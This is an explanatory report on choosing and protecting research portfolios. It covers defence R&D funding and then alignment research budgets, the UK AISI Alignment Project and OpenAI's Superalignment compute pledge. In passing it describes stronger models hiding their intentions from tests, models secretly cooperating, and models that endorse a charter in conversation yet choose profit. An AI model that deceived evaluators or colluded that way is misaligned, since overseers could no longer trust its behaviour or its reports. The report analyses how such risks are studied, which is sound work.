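The modest pump comes first because it will probably work and the Navy will probably use it. The energy project comes last only because its chance of reaching use is estimated at 5%, which is the hardest number in the table to justify. If that chance were really 45%, the project would come first. Multiplying the factors also compounds errors, so an enthusiastic panel that rated all three 20% too high would overstate the expected value by 73%.

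A ranking is also a poor way to choose a set of projects. Suppose the Navy needs both a new sonar and a new battery. Two sonar projects have a 60% and a 50% chance of success, and one battery project has a 30% chance. If the Navy can afford two projects and picks the two most likely to succeed, it has no chance of getting the battery. If it picks the better sonar project and the battery project, it has an 18% chance of getting both, assuming the projects succeed or fail independently. Paying for all three raises the chance to 24%.

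*Choosing Defense Project Portfolios* (Chow, Silberglitt and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version of PortMan that searches billions or trillions of possible project combinations for the one most likely to meet a set of requirements while restraining costs. The costs include developing and fielding the resulting systems as well as finishing the research. Managers can also use the tool to find the best total budget.

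The method therefore needs a list of requirements before it can recommend anything. It is well suited to filling known gaps, but it would give no credit to a project that might reveal a need nobody has noticed. Its results can also look precise when there is little evidence behind them, because a computer can rank a trillion combinations whether the inputs are measurements or guesses.

### Stopping early or waiting longer

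A funder that can't predict which projects will succeed can start more of them and stop the ones that disappoint. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, works this way. Its programme directors choose projects, agree milestones with the researchers and check progress regularly. They can end a project or change its milestones, budget or timetable.

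Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E's internal records. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018) shows that programme directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of them, rather than simply taking those with the best average scores. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020) describes how the agency then managed the projects. This management complements the way projects were selected, because a funder can take on riskier projects if it can stop paying for them. Neither paper compares ARPA-E with an otherwise identical agency that left its researchers alone, so they are better evidence of how active management works than of how much it achieves.

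Whether it is worthwhile to stop projects early depends on how much managers can learn from early progress. Suppose a funder has $30 million, each project costs $1 million in its first year and $2 million after that, and one project in ten would succeed if completed. The funder could complete ten projects and expect one success. Or it could start twenty, stop fifteen after a year and complete five. The twenty would include two future successes on average. If managers could always recognise these after a year, the funder would get twice as many successes for the same money. If they kept only half of them, it would do no better than by completing ten projects, and if they chose at random, it would get half as many successes.

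In biomedical research, waiting seems to work better. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The Institute funded people rather than projects, gave them about five years, and was forgiving at the first renewal. NIH grants were shorter, tied to a specific proposal, and harder to renew after a disappointing start.

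The Institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers. They also produced more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, as one would expect from people taking larger risks. But the Institute chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and although the researchers compared its scientists with other young prizewinners, they couldn't rule out that the Institute had spotted something missing from their data. Its funding is also generous, so some of the benefit may come from the money rather than the patience.

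ARPA-E's approach and the Institute's may be compatible. An engineer can usually measure after a year whether a battery stores more energy, whereas a biologist may learn little from a year of failed experiments. Frequent reviews suit research with reliable early measures of progress, but they encourage people to choose safe projects when those measures are missing.

### Where useful technologies came from

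Two American studies from the 1960s examined whether basic research has any practical benefit, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both traced successful technologies back to the research "events" that had made them possible.

For Project Hindsight, Department of Defense teams identified the scientific and technical advances that made weapon systems then in use, or nearly so, better than their predecessors. Almost all of these advances came from applied work aimed at a specific need, usually a military one, rather than from basic research with no particular use in mind.

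The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned TRACES, a study of five civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder and the electron microscope. Most of the important events the study found in their development were basic research.

The main reason for the difference was how far back each study looked. Project Hindsight went back only about 20 years, while TRACES covered around half a century. Suppose a physicist explained an effect in 1925, an engineer used it in a component in 1950, and the component went into a missile in 1960. Project Hindsight would have counted the engineer's work but treated the physicist's as already known, while TRACES would have counted both.

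The choice of cases also affected the results. Researchers who compare a new missile with the previous model mostly find improvements to known technology, because both depend on the same basic science. A new kind of product, such as the contraceptive pill, draws on more science that nobody had used before. Each study reached the conclusion that suited its sponsor, but the studies' designs are enough to explain the results.

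The two studies show that a funder who counts results over 20 years will see much less value in basic research than one who counts them over 50. They could not show how much a funder should spend on basic research, because both began with successes and so missed all the basic and applied projects that led nowhere. If 100 basic projects produced five of the events behind a technology and 10 applied projects produced three, basic research would account for most of the events, but basic projects would succeed much less often.

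### How leading companies protect long-term research

For its 2017 comparison, GAO interviewed managers at Amazon, Dow Chemical, General Motors, Honeywell, IBM, Qualcomm, Siemens and Valvoline. These companies spend about a fifth of their research money on disruptive work, and how they protect that share is more informative than its size.

The companies put different managers in charge of incremental and disruptive research. Business units, which sell the products, fund the incremental projects and generally don't plan more than five years ahead. A central research organisation usually chooses the disruptive projects, and the business units have little influence over them until someone has shown that the technology works. At IBM, the business units help pay for disruptive research, but the central organisation carries it out. This work takes about 15 to 20% of IBM's research and development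 budget.

General Motors goes further with what it calls internal startups. Only the chief technology officer and the head of the research laboratories can approve one, and only they and the project team know the details. These projects get enough money to move about three times as fast as usual, and roughly half succeed. That rate is high for research described as disruptive, so the company may be choosing less speculative projects than that word implies.

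Projects get more supervision as their budgets grow. Scientists can pursue small exploratory ideas with a supervisor's approval or without any approval. At Dow, a project that proves feasible enters a series of stages, each with a larger budget and a harder test. IBM's leaders review larger projects at least every three months and sometimes end them.

Protected research still needs a user. Qualcomm's researchers sometimes meet resistance from colleagues when a new technology would replace those colleagues' products. The researchers may then demonstrate it to outside customers, who can ask the product teams for it.

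GAO chose these companies because they were large, profitable and recognised for innovation, and its account of their methods comes from their own managers. It didn't look for companies that had protected a fifth of their research money and failed anyway. Its findings therefore show that some successful companies use an 80:20 split, but not that the split caused their success.

#### The Department of Defense's different approach

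DARPA resembles a company's central research organisation. It requested $2.9 billion for 2017, about 23% of the Defense Department's science and technology budget. The Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories have less freedom. In 2015, the Naval Research Laboratory received 19% of its $1.2 billion in funding directly, and the rest came from customers, mostly elsewhere in the military, who wanted specific work. Up to four organisations could review a laboratory's proposals before they reached the Department's leadership. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that these reviews sometimes favoured near-term projects.

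A project could also wait almost two years between proposal and funding, whereas the companies planned and started projects in the same year. Congress had let laboratory directors spend up to 3% of their funds on research and other priorities of their choosing, but the directors hadn't used the full amount, partly because they were reluctant to charge customers for it. Congress then changed the range to 2% to 4%.

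The Navy protected ambitious work by dividing its science and technology money into "strategic buckets", each with a rough minimum share. It planned to put more than $313 million in 2017 into a bucket for potentially transformative technologies.

GAO recommended that the Department define a mix of incremental and disruptive research for each military department every year, and check whether it achieved that mix. In April 2026, GAO reported that the Department still hadn't done so. A study of the idea, due by July 2025, was never completed. The Department argues that any target proportion is subjective and could vary with the mission and the technology. That is a good reason not to impose one ratio on all the military departments, but GAO had asked for a separate mix for each, which could change every year. The Department has acted on two related recommendations, by involving future users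 earlier and supporting more prototypes of disruptive technologies.

#### Reviewers without control of the budget

Clear priorities have little effect if the people who set them can't influence spending. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) examined the office that oversees the Defense Department's research. The office named 14 critical technology areas in 2022 and drew up a plan for each, but it hasn't told the military departments how much to invest in them. It also has no legal power to certify that their budgets match the priorities. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress removed the office's authority over how research money is allocated.

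The military departments have acted independently to varying degrees. No law or policy requires their science and technology strategies to match the Department-wide strategy of 2023, and the Air Force's strategy dates from 2019. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the research office power to certify budgets, and the Department agreed to align the strategies and issue investment guidance.

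The office has also been changing how it counts success. The Department had generally counted a technology as having moved out of research only when a programme to buy equipment adopted it. Since August 2022, it has also counted technologies that the military puts directly into use or that the Department passes to industry or another government agency. Under the wider definition, researchers get credit for useful results that were previously left out. The change will also raise the reported success rate even if the research gets no better, so figures from before and after it aren't comparable.

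## Applying a portfolio review to an alignment programme

An AI lab could use the same methods on its alignment research. It would sort projects by time horizon, question each proposal, score them all and decide how to divide the money. In the invented example below, the lab has a budget of 100 units and eight projects that would cost 160 units in total.

| Project | Years to a usable result | Cost | Value (out of 10) | Chance of success | Chance of use | Score | Score per 10 units |
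|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring released models | Under 1 | 35 | 5 | 90% | 100% | 4.50 | 1.29 |
| Testing the next model | Under 1 | 20 | 4 | 90% | 90% | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Retraining to fix known misbehaviour | Under 1 | 20 | 4 | 80% | 90% | 2.88 | 1.44 |
| Document training | 1 to 3 | 25 | 6 | 50% | 80% | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| Interpretability | 1 to 3 | 20 | 9 | 30% | 60% | 1.62 | 0.81 |
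| Debate | Over 3 | 15 | 9 | 20% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Learning theory | Over 3 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AI without goals | Over 3 | 15 | 10 | 10% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Document training teaches a model its developer's principles by training it on a large body of writing about them. The interpretability project looks inside models for hidden goals. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Learning theory tries to explain why training produces one kind of behaviour rather than another. The last project would build a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

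The score is the value multiplied by both chances. The chance of use is the chance that the lab would put a successful result into its released models, and labs' current practice is some evidence of it. Labs already monitor their models, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight methods in production. These are ways to supervise AI on work that people can't easily check. Debate is one of them, so a 40% chance of use for debate may be generous.

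The four projects with the highest scores for their cost are testing, retraining, monitoring and document training. Together they cost exactly 100 units, so a lab that followed the ranking would fund only these four. Interpretability would narrowly miss the cutoff, and the three projects that need more than three years would get no funding. The multiplication penalises long-horizon work twice, because research that is far from finished is less likely to succeed and less likely to reach a product.

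As in the Navy example, the ranking depends on guesses. Debate would rank above document training if its chance of success were just above 40% instead of 20%. Accounting also affects what the programme can fund. If the lab treated monitoring as a cost of running its models and charged it to the teams that run them, the 35 units this freed would pay for both interpretability and debate.

### Eight questions for one project

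If the lab put DARPA's eight questions to the document training project, it might get these answers:

1. **Goal:** a model that follows its developer's principles in situations its training examples don't cover.
2. **Current practice:** labs train models on examples of good behaviour, but they can't write an example for every situation.
3. **What is new:** the model first reads many documents that describe the principles and how to apply them.
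4. **Who benefits:** everyone affected by later models, and the lab, which could sell a more reliable product.
5. **Risks:** the model may learn to recite the principles without acting on them.
6. **Cost:** 25 units.
7. **Time:** two years.
8. **Exams:** after one year, a model that has read about seven rules but seen examples of only five must follow the other two at least 90% of the time. After two years, a model must keep following its rules even when 2% of its examples favour breaking them.

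A real experiment closely resembles both exams. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose crews for fictional trading ships. Some models had already been trained on documents about dispatchers who followed a seven-rule charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit.

Document training would have failed both tests. The largest model had seen no later examples of two of the rules. It followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had read unrelated documents. In another experiment, the charter and profit led to the same choice in every training example. The charter-trained model then followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. This fell to 13% when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of its 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit.

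Baines and colleagues caution that labs may do this training differently in practice, so a reviewer who knew a lab's unpublished methods might be more hopeful. A reviewer who accepted the results without this caveat might cut the project's chance of success from 50% to 30%. Its score per 10 units would then fall to 0.58, and interpretability would replace it in the budget.

### Reserving shares for longer-term work

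Suppose the lab instead reserves 55 units for projects due within a year, 20 for those due in one to three years and 25 for longer projects. If it picks the highest-scoring combination it can afford in each group, it funds monitoring, testing, interpretability, debate and learning theory, but no longer funds retraining or document training.

This portfolio totals 10.4 on the original scores, compared with 13.0 for the single ranking, so reserving shares reduces the lab's expected value by about a fifth. The sizes of the shares are also somewhat arbitrary. Moving five units from the longest-term group to the middle one would replace interpretability with document training and leave too little for learning theory.

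The best reason to accept this loss is that the four top-ranked projects all rely on a model's visible behaviour to show what it will do later or when nobody is watching. Stronger models might hide their intentions well enough to make all four projects worthless, while interpretability, debate and learning theory kept their value. If the chance of this is above 50%, the reserved portfolio is the better choice. The three surviving projects would probably be worth more once the other protections had failed. If they were worth twice as much, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

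### Projects that fail together

A lab may need only one alignment method that works, so it should consider the chance of at least one success as well as the average number of successes. If five projects are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If all five depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, that chance is 10%. Most real sets of projects fall between these two cases.

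| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance of success if it is true | Each project's overall chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | Not applicable | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The average number of successes is 0.5 in every row, so scoring the projects one at a time would make all four sets look equally good. To tell the sets apart, reviewers have to judge the projects together and ask which assumptions each one depends on.

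Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did a similar review of seven alignment techniques, checking each against seven conditions in which it might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or models that secretly cooperate with each other. The techniques that labs can easily add to existing training, including training on human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses.

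In Dung and Mai's analysis, AI debate had mostly different weaknesses from representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions, a model generalising dangerously from its alignment training, clearly threatened both, and it also threatened four of the other five techniques. Debate and representation engineering may therefore be worth more as a pair than their separate scores suggest. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on theoretical arguments rather than experiments.

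Theoretical projects can share an assumption too. Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers founded in 2026, wants to prove that methods such as debate would make models safe if training worked in certain ways. It accepts that these conditions may not strictly hold for real neural networks. If several proofs rely on the same condition and it fails, they could all be irrelevant.

### The Alignment Project

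The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has tried to build a varied portfolio of this kind. It launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and a new total of £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

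£27 million (about $36 million) is a large sum for alignment research outside the labs. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. But by the estimates given earlier, Anthropic spends roughly $36 million on compute for safety work in one to three weeks.

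#### How it chose projects

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged short first-stage proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver, and rejected all but 101. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their plans with help from an assigned "research sponsor", who could not sit on the final assessment panel (UK AISI, *How to apply*). Grants went to 59% of shortlisted applicants and at most 7.5% of all applicants.

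Two of the criteria could count against long-horizon work, because applicants had to promise tangible outputs and a realistic timetable. UK AISI offset this through the subjects it invited. UK AISI says it deliberately focused on areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates, and its list of priorities ran from theory to experiments. The winners work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and UK AISI describes three of them in detail:

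- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little tendency to pursue goals as possible.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
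- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm that could make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

All three resemble the long-horizon projects that the single ranking rejected, and they seem unlikely to fail for the same reason. But some of the grants are short for such work. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the four Canadian projects received $165,000 each for one year, with a possible extension.

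#### Results so far

It is too early to judge the fund by its results. It partly paid for the document training experiments by Baines and colleagues, which are useful because they cast doubt on a method that labs take seriously. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reports that Bergemann and colleagues have also published a paper on the subject of their grant. Their paper studies how to encourage AI systems to be honest and obedient when nobody knows the systems' preferences or abilities. A paper published so soon after an award probably relies heavily on work done before it.

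UK AISI had planned to reopen applications to the fund in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution. A funder that stops after one round can't use what it learns from the first projects to choose better ones.

#### OpenAI's contribution

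OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that progress in AI may change which alignment approaches are useful. If today's main methods stop working, the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from teams outside the labs. Independent researchers can also pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

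This is the argument for judging projects together, and a sensible reason for a lab to pay for research it wouldn't do itself. But $7.5 million is a tiny amount for OpenAI, equal to about 80 minutes of compute spending at the rate its president expected for 2026. OpenAI says its money pays for more projects from the existing pool and doesn't influence the selection process.

Other labs support outside work in ways that also serve their own business. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) announces grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's training service. When the company has spare capacity, the credits cost it less than their list price, and they bring researchers to its product.

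#### How labs divide their own alignment effort

OpenAI says it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to "scalable methods", meant to keep alignment progress in step with capabilities, but it doesn't give a figure. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated from public information that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at one large AI company and less than 1% at another, with three more in between. Arb Research also lists OpenAI's safety teams, which covered subjects such as interpretability, robustness and oversight, though OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work. Team names show which subjects a lab has staffed, but not how many people work on each.

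Resolution claims that safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Its founders chose not to join a lab partly because they expected urgent work on current models to pull them away from other approaches. They were raising money for an alternative when they wrote this, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But the ranking above shows how a lab could reach the same result without anyone intending it, because each near-term project ranks higher on its own merits.

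### Where the review breaks down

#### No agreed measure of success

An alignment reviewer may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about whether a stronger model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing about some questions like this, even after breaking them into smaller parts. One wrong answer could invalidate a safety assessment that relies on it.

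The lab can ask several reviewers to score each project separately and keep a record of where they disagree. Two reviewers who give a project a 0% and a 20% chance of success have the same average as two who both say 10%, but the first pair's disagreement may be worth discussing. The lab could then fund a few projects that only one reviewer strongly supports, much as ARPA-E does. If five reviewers spent two days on each of the eight projects, the review would take 80 days of senior researchers' time.

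#### A deadline set by capability progress

A funder of basic physics can wait decades for a result, but an alignment method is worth much less if it arrives after the model it was meant for. The lab could therefore multiply each project's score by its chance of finishing in time. If the learning theory project had a 50% chance of finishing before a dangerous model arrived, its score would halve to 0.15. This correction is reasonable, but it pushes long-horizon work even further down the ranking and encourages researchers to promise results sooner than they can deliver.

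Staged funding avoids some of this. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, promised Resolution $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. A lab could likewise make later payments depend on the pace of AI progress, though researchers can't safely hire people with money they might not get.

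Reviewing also takes time. UK AISI planned to make its decisions within four months of opening applications but took almost seven to announce the grants. A lab can move faster with fewer proposals, but would have to give up some of the checks.

#### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

A lab's own reviewers may depend for promotion on managers who need the next model to succeed, and they may not want to reject a colleague's project. Outside reviewers don't have these problems, but they often have other conflicts of interest. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, declared that several of the agenda's recommendations match services their employer sells, such as testing AI systems for weaknesses. Another contributor, who had co-founded a startup that makes monitoring tools, made a similar declaration.

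The Alignment Project has close ties to the people it might fund or affect. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and UK AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. Bengio advises the fund on its direction and founded LawZero, which won a grant. None of this shows that anyone influenced a decision improperly.

A ban on everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people best able to judge the proposals. Reviewers can instead declare their interests and step aside from particular decisions. This is easy to do, but it doesn't help if the whole panel has the same blind spot.

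#### Results that can't be published

A lab may have good reasons to keep alignment results secret. Describing a monitor in detail could help someone evade it, and describing a new training method could help competitors. But secrecy removes the outside criticism that would normally catch mistakes. Baines and colleagues can't tell how far their findings apply to the labs' own models, because labs don't publish enough about how they train those models.

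A lab could let a few outside reviewers see everything in confidence and publish a short summary that includes the projects that failed. It would have to pay for vetting and secure access. Resolution expects labs to demand a lot of security before they share their most capable models, and hopes to be large enough to spread the cost across many projects. Other labs would still miss most of the benefit, since they can't reproduce or use a method from a summary.

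#### Targets that researchers can meet without solving the problem

In the document training experiments, Baines and colleagues also asked the models about the charter in ordinary conversation. One model followed the charter 90% of the time and another 13% of the time, but they endorsed it about equally often. A team aiming for a good score in conversation would have met its target with either model. After a different kind of training, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning before choosing profit.

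Payment rules can strengthen the incentive to choose easy targets. UK AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. This protects public money, but a small team without savings has good reason to propose only milestones it is sure to reach.

The lab could have a separate group write the final test and keep it hidden from the researchers until they finish. The group would need to write a new test for each round, because researchers could prepare for one they had already seen. If this work took 10 of the 100 units, it would cost as much as the whole learning theory project.

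Researchers would also have less reason to game a target if an honest failure didn't end their funding. Resolution is still working out how to run a programme this way. Its advertisement for an operations chief, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, includes the question of how to "sustain a culture of celebrating negative research results". A lab that rewarded failure would again need senior researchers to spend time reading the work closely enough to tell a well-run experiment from a careless one.

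## Promised and required minimum shares

A lab can take chips away from even well-chosen alignment projects the next quarter. Ring-fencing would prevent this by reserving compute for one purpose, so that managers can't move it to another. A lab can promise a reserved share, or a government can require one.

### What makes a promise binding

A promise binds a lab only if outsiders can tell when the lab has broken it and the lab loses something by breaking it. The promise therefore has to state an amount, the total it is a share of, and the period it covers. It also needs an owner who controls the resources, an independent check and a penalty.

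For example, a lab might promise to give alignment research at least 10% of the chip-hours it uses in each quarter of 2027. The head of alignment would decide how to use them, and an outside auditor would publish the result. If the lab fell short, it would owe twice the missing hours in the following quarter.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team to study how to control AI far more capable than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

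| Element | OpenAI's pledge |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 20% |
| Total | Compute secured by July 2023, with no amount given |
| Period | Four years, ending in July 2027, with no yearly schedule |
| Owner | Unclear, because OpenAI called the new team its chief bet but expected many teams to contribute |
| Check | None |
| Penalty | None, apart from bad publicity |

### What the Superalignment team received

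*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune the team never got close to 20%. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

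OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. It moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five of Fortune's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the first account is right, the team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing with the other executives, a dependence that ring-fencing removes.

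Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated for the New Yorker, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (April 2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, they found that the team received around 1% to 2%, presumably of OpenAI's compute while the team existed, on the oldest hardware. This fits Fortune's account, though the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people.

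### What the 20% meant

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. Kahn gives three possible readings. To compare them, suppose that OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips by July 2023, a number invented for this example. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading | Chips for alignment in each of the four years | Total |
|---|---|---|
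| 20% every year | 20,000 each year | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 5,000 each year | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 for three years, then 17,000 | 20,000 chip-years |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% until the day it dissolved and still have been on schedule.

The pledge has also become much easier to keep. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In this example, the most generous reading of the pledge requires 80,000 chip-years, which those chips could supply in about 17 days, so OpenAI could still meet it before July 2027. Spread evenly over four years, that would take 20,000 chips. Although many people understood the pledge as a fifth of the company's compute, its literal terms may now require only about 1.2% of the 2025 total.

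#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI denies that it promised the compute to one team. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, it said the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI was still upholding it. On 1 August, Altman restated the commitment as allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024).

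The original announcement supports OpenAI on this point. In it, the company dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to help. Outsiders could easily miss that, and within weeks Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the 20% as going to the team.

But OpenAI's restatements widened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, which includes work the company must do before it can release a product. Altman's post also no longer limited the pledge to compute secured by July 2023. Read literally, the post commits OpenAI to far more compute than the original pledge, for a purpose that is far easier to satisfy.

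So OpenAI didn't necessarily break its pledge when it refused the team's requests, but it did leave the project it had called its chief bet badly short of compute. Neither the letter nor the post included a figure for the compute that other safety teams had received.

#### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI has since published a measure of staff time. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from existing researchers who moved from other areas, and growth sped up after the Hugging Face break-in.

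This is good evidence that OpenAI now puts more people on safety, but it doesn't show safety's share of the total. If safety took up 10% of researchers' time in January and all other research grew by 30%, safety's share would have risen to about 13%. The increase is weak evidence about long-term alignment research, because much of the work after the break-in was presumably on containing and monitoring current models.

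OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes other constraints that the company has accepted. OpenAI holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before release to customers. Outsiders cannot tell from these practices, or from the 20% that OpenAI quoted for monitoring in 2026, how much compute alignment research gets.

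OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project was a much smaller promise but a clearer one, because the sum and recipient were specified. An outside organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

### Protecting research inside a lab

OpenAI's executives usually divide its compute at their own discretion. This lets them respond within days to a promising result or an accident, and they presumably used the same discretion to move researchers into safety in 2026. But every long-term project has to compete for chips again each quarter with teams that can point to revenue. A person familiar with OpenAI's research told The Irish Times that for people outside the central teams, "it becomes increasingly political".

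A separate alignment team has its own leaders and priorities, so product deadlines are less likely to absorb its staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team had both and still ran short of chips. A separate team is also easy to abolish, and its methods are useless unless the engineers who train commercial models adopt them.

Placing safety researchers inside other teams makes it easier for those teams to adopt their work. OpenAI did this with the Superalignment staff in 2024. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority. An alignment researcher on a product team may spend most of the year on the next release. Outsiders also can no longer check for cutbacks by counting the members of a separate safety team.

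Ring-fencing compute directly addresses the problem the Superalignment team had. Its main drawback is that chips can sit idle. Suppose a lab reserves 10% of its compute for alignment, and the researchers need 7% in most weeks but 14% when they test a method on a large model. Under a rigid rule, 3% of the lab's compute would sit idle in ordinary weeks, and the researchers would be 4% short during tests. If they could lend out unused compute and reclaim it later, the surplus from four ordinary weeks would cover the shortfall in three weeks of testing.

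A lab that lends alignment resources to product work needs a deadline for returning them. OpenAI's pledge allowed it to postpone nearly all of the promised compute to the fourth year, so nobody could show in the first year that the company was behind.

A lab could combine these arrangements by reserving compute for alignment work in general, letting a research head with no product targets allocate it, and placing the researchers wherever they are most useful. This would probably have served OpenAI better than a separate team with no guaranteed compute, although one company's experience is weak evidence for any structure. The reservation would protect researchers from other managers, but the board or chief executive could still lift it if they changed strategy.

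### Shares that a government could require

A lab that reserves chips for alignment may fall behind rivals that don't. A law could remove that disadvantage among domestic labs by imposing the same minimum on all of them.

#### 70% for customers and 25% for safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a law that would require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. Developers would also have to use at least 25% for published safety research or donate that share to safety nonprofits. They could use the remaining 5% as they liked, including for capability research.

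In the first half of 2026, paying and free users together accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's compute, and safety work for about 4% if July was typical. To comply, Anthropic would have to double the share for users and multiply the share for safety work by six. Everything else would shrink from about 62% of its compute to 5%.

That is deliberate, because the main aim is to slow capability research while letting companies keep earning. The group is confident that such aggressive limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Members disagree about how valuable it would be to start today.

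##### Why publication replaces a definition

A regulator enforcing a safety minimum would normally have to decide which projects count as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be very hard, because companies know much more about their projects than the regulator does and most research will probably mix safety with capability. It proposes that auditors check whether the company has published the work instead of whether the work is about safety.

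Suppose a new training method costs $10 million to develop. It would earn a lab $30 million if only that lab had it, but $4 million if every competitor could use it too. The lab would make a profit of $20 million by developing the method in secret, but would lose $6 million if it had to publish it. Publishing an alignment method reduces its value to the lab much less, because the lab also benefits when its rivals have fewer accidents.

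However, the incentive is weaker than this example suggests. Under a legal minimum, the lab has to spend the $10 million on published research of some kind, so the cost doesn't affect which project it chooses. If a published alignment project were worth only $1 million to the lab, it would still prefer the training method, which is worth $4 million. Publication removes most of the reward for doing capability research with safety compute, but perhaps not all of it. The group allows for such spillovers in its forecasts by assuming that the 25% for safety speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute for capability research would.

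Requiring publication can also make the safety research worse. A lab that had to release all its code might keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, so the results might not apply to the systems that matter most. The proposal therefore lets companies withhold some code, such as anything that would reveal a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability advances were published.

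##### Why the minimum would start near 5%

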